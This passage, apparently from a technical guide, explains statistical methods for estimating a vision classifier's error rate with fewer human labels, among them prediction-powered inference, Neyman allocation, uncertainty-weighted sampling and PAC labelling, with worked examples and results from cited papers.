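With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the proxy. In the example, the best λ is about 0.79, which gives an estimate of 17.2% and raises the effective sample size to about 390.

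Chen and colleagues found that when unchecked images far outnumber checked ones, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and proxy verdicts. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 and its square is 0.50, so the proxy saves about half the labels.

In the next table, the error rates on the 200 checked images stay at 18% and 13%, but the disagreement rate between people and the proxy varies.

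| Disagreement | What 200 labels are worth with λ = 1 | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 370 | 390 |
| 15% | 200 | 250 |
| 20% | 150 | 210 |

At 15% disagreement, the original method gains nothing, and at 20% it is worse than ignoring the proxy. With a well-chosen weight, the proxy does no harm in large samples, but its benefit can become negligible.

#### Rare errors

The gain also shrinks when errors are rare. A proxy that flags 80% of the system's errors and 5% of its correct answers saves about 55% of the human labels if the system is wrong on 18% of images. At an error rate of 1.8%, it saves only 17%, because about three quarters of its flags are false alarms. At 0.5%, it saves about 5%.

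Chen and colleagues found an even smaller gain on real images. They estimated the share of melanomas, a form of skin cancer, in a collection of 33,126 photographs of skin lesions, where the true share was 1.8%. A classifier based on CLIP embeddings distinguished melanomas from other lesions with an AUC of 0.83. To detect a difference of one percentage point with 80% probability, the researchers needed 1,334 labels without the classifier and 1,296 with it, a reduction of 3%. The same arithmetic applies to estimating the error rate of a vision system that is wrong on 1.8% of its images.

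The method should therefore help more on a slice with a 30% error rate than on a test set with 2%. However, a slice may contain too few unchecked images for the method to give its full benefit. Chen and colleagues also used their method to compare the proportions of two types of pancreatic cell. The squared correlation was 0.98, so by the rule about 16 labels could replace the usual 785. With only 500 unlabelled cells for the proxy, they still needed 306 labels. In their simulations, most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 20 unlabelled examples per labelled one.

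#### Small samples and comparisons

The formulas assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is less accurate for small samples. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the formulas were too optimistic for some samples of 20 labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) recommends a bootstrap when there are fewer than 50 human labels. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing data and measures how much the estimate varies between them.

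Their software is intended for evaluating AI agents that work with language and tools, and the results come from simulated data, not images. With 500 human labels and 1,000 proxy labels, the effective sample size rose to about 1,100 at a correlation of 0.9 but stayed near 500 at 0.1. The 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time at every correlation tested, while intervals based on the proxy alone almost never did.

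A developer may also want to know whether a repair worked. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the same estimator to the difference between two machine translation systems. The number of human labels saved depends on the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a proxy can be accurate on single answers and still be poor at detecting which system is better. Testing both systems on the same inputs generally gave more precise results than testing them on separate ones. The mathematics also applies to two versions of a classifier, but the paper measured the savings for translation.

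### Choosing which images people label

So far, people have labelled a simple random sample. They can learn more from the same number of labels by concentrating on the images whose verdicts are hardest to predict, as long as the calculation accounts for the uneven selection.

#### Dividing the images into strata

A stratum is a group formed before sampling, for example by confidence, weather or hospital. Suppose a classifier is confident on 8,000 of 10,000 images, with an error rate of 5%, and doubtful on the other 2,000, with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 12%. A developer who can afford 200 labels could divide them in proportion to the size of each stratum or use Neyman allocation:

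labels for a stratum ∝ number of images in it × standard deviation of its verdicts

For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard deviation is √(r × (1 − r)), where r is the stratum's error rate. It is 0.22 for the confident images and 0.49 for the doubtful ones.

| Choice of images | Confident | Doubtful | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 160 | About 40 | 200 |
| In proportion to size | 160 | 40 | 246 |
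| Neyman allocation | 128 | 72 | 285 |

The improvement does not require using proxy verdicts in the estimate. The developer measures the error rate in each stratum and weights it by the stratum's share of all images, which gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. Averaging the 200 labels without these weights would give 17.6%, because doubtful images are overrepresented in the sample.

The true standard deviations are unknown before labelling, so Martinon and colleagues estimate them from the proxy labels, following Fogliato and colleagues' 2024 work on evaluating vision models. The software can also run prediction-powered inference separately in each stratum, with its own λ, which helps when the proxy is reliable on some kinds of image and poor on others. The threshold of 50 human labels then applies to each stratum, so ten strata need at least 500 labels or a bootstrap.

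Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, but it assigns few labels to a small slice, which a developer may want to measure separately. If the slice contains 1% of the images and its verdicts vary as much as those in other slices, it gets 2 of the 200 labels. Measuring that slice's error rate to within 10 points takes about 81 labeled images from it.

#### Labelling uncertain images more often

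Active statistical inference gives every image its own chance of receiving an exact label. One common rule makes this chance proportional to the uncertainty of the model that supplies the proxy labels. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty is twice the smaller of the model's two probabilities, so it is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.99.

The estimate starts with the proxy label for every image. For each image that people label, it adds the following correction before averaging over the whole collection:

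(human label − proxy label) ÷ chance of selection

An image with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten similar images, so its correction counts ten times. This keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every image has some chance of selection. But if the proxy is confidently wrong about an image with a 2% chance, people will usually not see it, and when they do, the correction counts 50 times. A few such images can change the estimate sharply.

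Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this weakness. Their program fits a smooth curve relating the chance of selection to uncertainty, rather than making the two strictly proportional, and chooses the curve that gives the most precise estimate for the available number of labels. It can also target a comparison between groups, in which case images from a small group contribute more to the variance in their formula. If a tenth of the patients belong to one group, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the best plan makes each of those patients nine times as likely to be selected as each patient in the other group, so people label about the same number of images from each.

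They tested the method on CheXpert, using an existing network that predicts enlarged hearts, to compare how common the condition is in patients above and below age 40. People labeled 10% to 20% of the images, and the effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels collected. The method did better than selecting images in proportion to uncertainty and better than prediction-powered inference with a random sample.

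This test used medical images, but it measured a difference in disease rather than in a classifier's error rate. To apply the method to errors, a developer would need a proxy that predicts whether the classifier's answer is right. The classifier's confidence can serve as that proxy, but it is least informative about confident errors.

#### Building a complete set of labels

Some developers need a label for every image, for example to search for slices, and not just an estimated rate. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, let a model label the easy images and people label the rest. The procedure guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the share of wrong labels in the whole set stays below a chosen limit such as 5%:

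1. A model labels every image and records its uncertainty.
2. People label a random sample.
3. For each possible uncertainty threshold, a program calculates an upper bound on the share of images that would end up with a wrong label if people labelled only the images above that threshold.
4. The program chooses a threshold that keeps this bound within the limit.
5. People label every image at or above the threshold, and the model's labels remain for the others.

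On ImageNet, with a ResNet-152 as the labelling model, the procedure cut the number of human labels needed by about 60%. In 95% of 1,000 repetitions, no more than 4.7% of the final labels were wrong, compared with 21.7% of the labels from the model alone. The guarantee assumes the human labels are correct, but many of ImageNet's are not.

A fixed threshold worked about as well on ImageNet. Having people label only the images whose uncertainty was at least 0.1 also saved 60% of the human labels, and 3.2% of the final labels were wrong. But the same rule left 10.1% of the labels wrong on headlines about global warming, where GPT-4o supplied the cheap labels. The procedure stayed within the 5% limit there but saved only 28% of the human labels.

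The remaining wrong labels are those the model assigned with high confidence, and they may all fall in one slice. In a set of 50,000 images, a 5% error limit allows 2,500 wrong labels, enough to mislabel every image in a slice that makes up 1% of the set. If the labelling model is also the system under test, its confident errors become the reference answers, so the test cannot detect them.

Candès and colleagues suggest adjusting the model's uncertainty separately for each cluster of data, using a small labelled sample from that cluster. On news articles grouped by publisher, this raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%. They did not report this adjustment for images, and it does not extend the guarantee to each cluster. A developer can instead run the whole procedure on just the slice that matters. However, someone must first find the slice's images, and a slice of a few hundred may need human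 labels for almost all of them.
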